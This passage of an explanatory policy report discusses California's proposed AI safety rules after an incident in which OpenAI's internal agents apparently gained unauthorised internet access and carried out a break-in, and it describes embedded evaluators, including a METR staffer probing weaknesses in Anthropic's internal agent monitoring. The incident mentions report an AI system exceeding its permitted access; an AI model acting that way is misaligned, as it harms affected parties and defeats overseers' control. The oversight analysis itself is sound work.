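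On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to convene experts and recommend changes within two months. The order, which Random Length News describes, asked them to consider:

- independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers have to file;
- verification organisations working inside the companies;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
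- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include cases like Hugging Face.

Some of these ideas were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

The four experts' recommendations came out on 18 November. The table compares the main ones, as CalMatters and Random Length News report them, with the summer's events. The second column gives a judgement of what each recommendation would have changed.

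| Recommendation | Likely effect in a case like Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Report more kinds of safety incident | Large: OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in, and perhaps the signs in May |
| Report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days | Small: OpenAI went public two days after detecting the activity |
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Potentially large: the behaviour began in training |
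| Disclose the computing power used to automate AI development | None on the break-in, but it would show how much of the work AI was doing |
| Prove that models can be shut down, and let the state order an emergency shutdown | Small: OpenAI began stopping the tests once it noticed the problem |

The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. If the definition had covered unauthorised internet access by an internal model, the state could have received a report under a 48-hour rule before the end of May, six weeks before the break-in.

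Verification would help officials who can't check the quarterly summaries themselves. CalMatters' list of recommendations includes no specific change to the summaries, so legislators would still need to decide whether an outside organisation must verify the assessment behind each one. The proposed disclosure of computing power would fit easily into a quarterly form, and officials would need the figure to enforce another proposal, a limit on using AI to design AI.

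Under the proposal, the state could step in when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. This shutdown power would make the summaries more useful, because officials would use them to decide whether to intervene.

The experts also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would restore part of what legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has since won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

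### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, so they could not see how a company's staff used or monitored the models. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work, including access to internal systems, staff and documents. They usually work in the company's offices. The nearest equivalent in the nuclear industry is the resident inspector, although the inspector works for the government.

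METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic did not know about that weakness, so it could not have included it in a quarterly summary.

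The second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, had much tighter limits. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research worked on site for six days and could not query the model involved. They examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards or its response had worked, Mission Local reports. Their report therefore revealed much more about the agents than about the company's failings.

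Charnock and colleagues propose something more permanent in their paper on embedded assessments:

- Evaluators would work continuously, and would examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as intended.
- They would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would have to explain any refusal.
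- They would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, listing the recommendations that the company had not yet addressed.
- The company could redact sensitive information but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction affected their conclusions.
- Serious concerns would go to the company's board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues would add a government body as the practice matures.

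They acknowledge several drawbacks. Evaluators inside a company will come across trade secrets, so the company may need to supervise them and restrict their next jobs. A court could order the evaluators to hand over what they found. While the practice is voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. Few organisations are qualified to do the work.

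The companies have since adopted parts of this model. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which describes assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. An agreed scope can leave out the most awkward question, as it did in August, and a delay of a few weeks would matter for a quarterly report.

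The evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs, according to CalMatters. The governor's experts suggested that state officials might assign evaluators to companies, which would reduce that pressure.

Embedded evaluators are better than a state office at finding a hidden fault, and their public reports let outsiders judge the company. But the evaluators can't make a company take part or fix what they find. The state can require a summary even from companies that would never invite evaluators in, and can use it as a record in court.

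Embedded assessments and periodic reports would work well together. Charnock and colleagues point out that an embedded assessment could supply evidence for the internal-use reports that SB 53 requires. A state could ask each developer to attach its evaluators' latest report to the quarterly summary and list the faults it had not yet fixed. Developers without evaluators would have to explain what other evidence supported their risk ratings.
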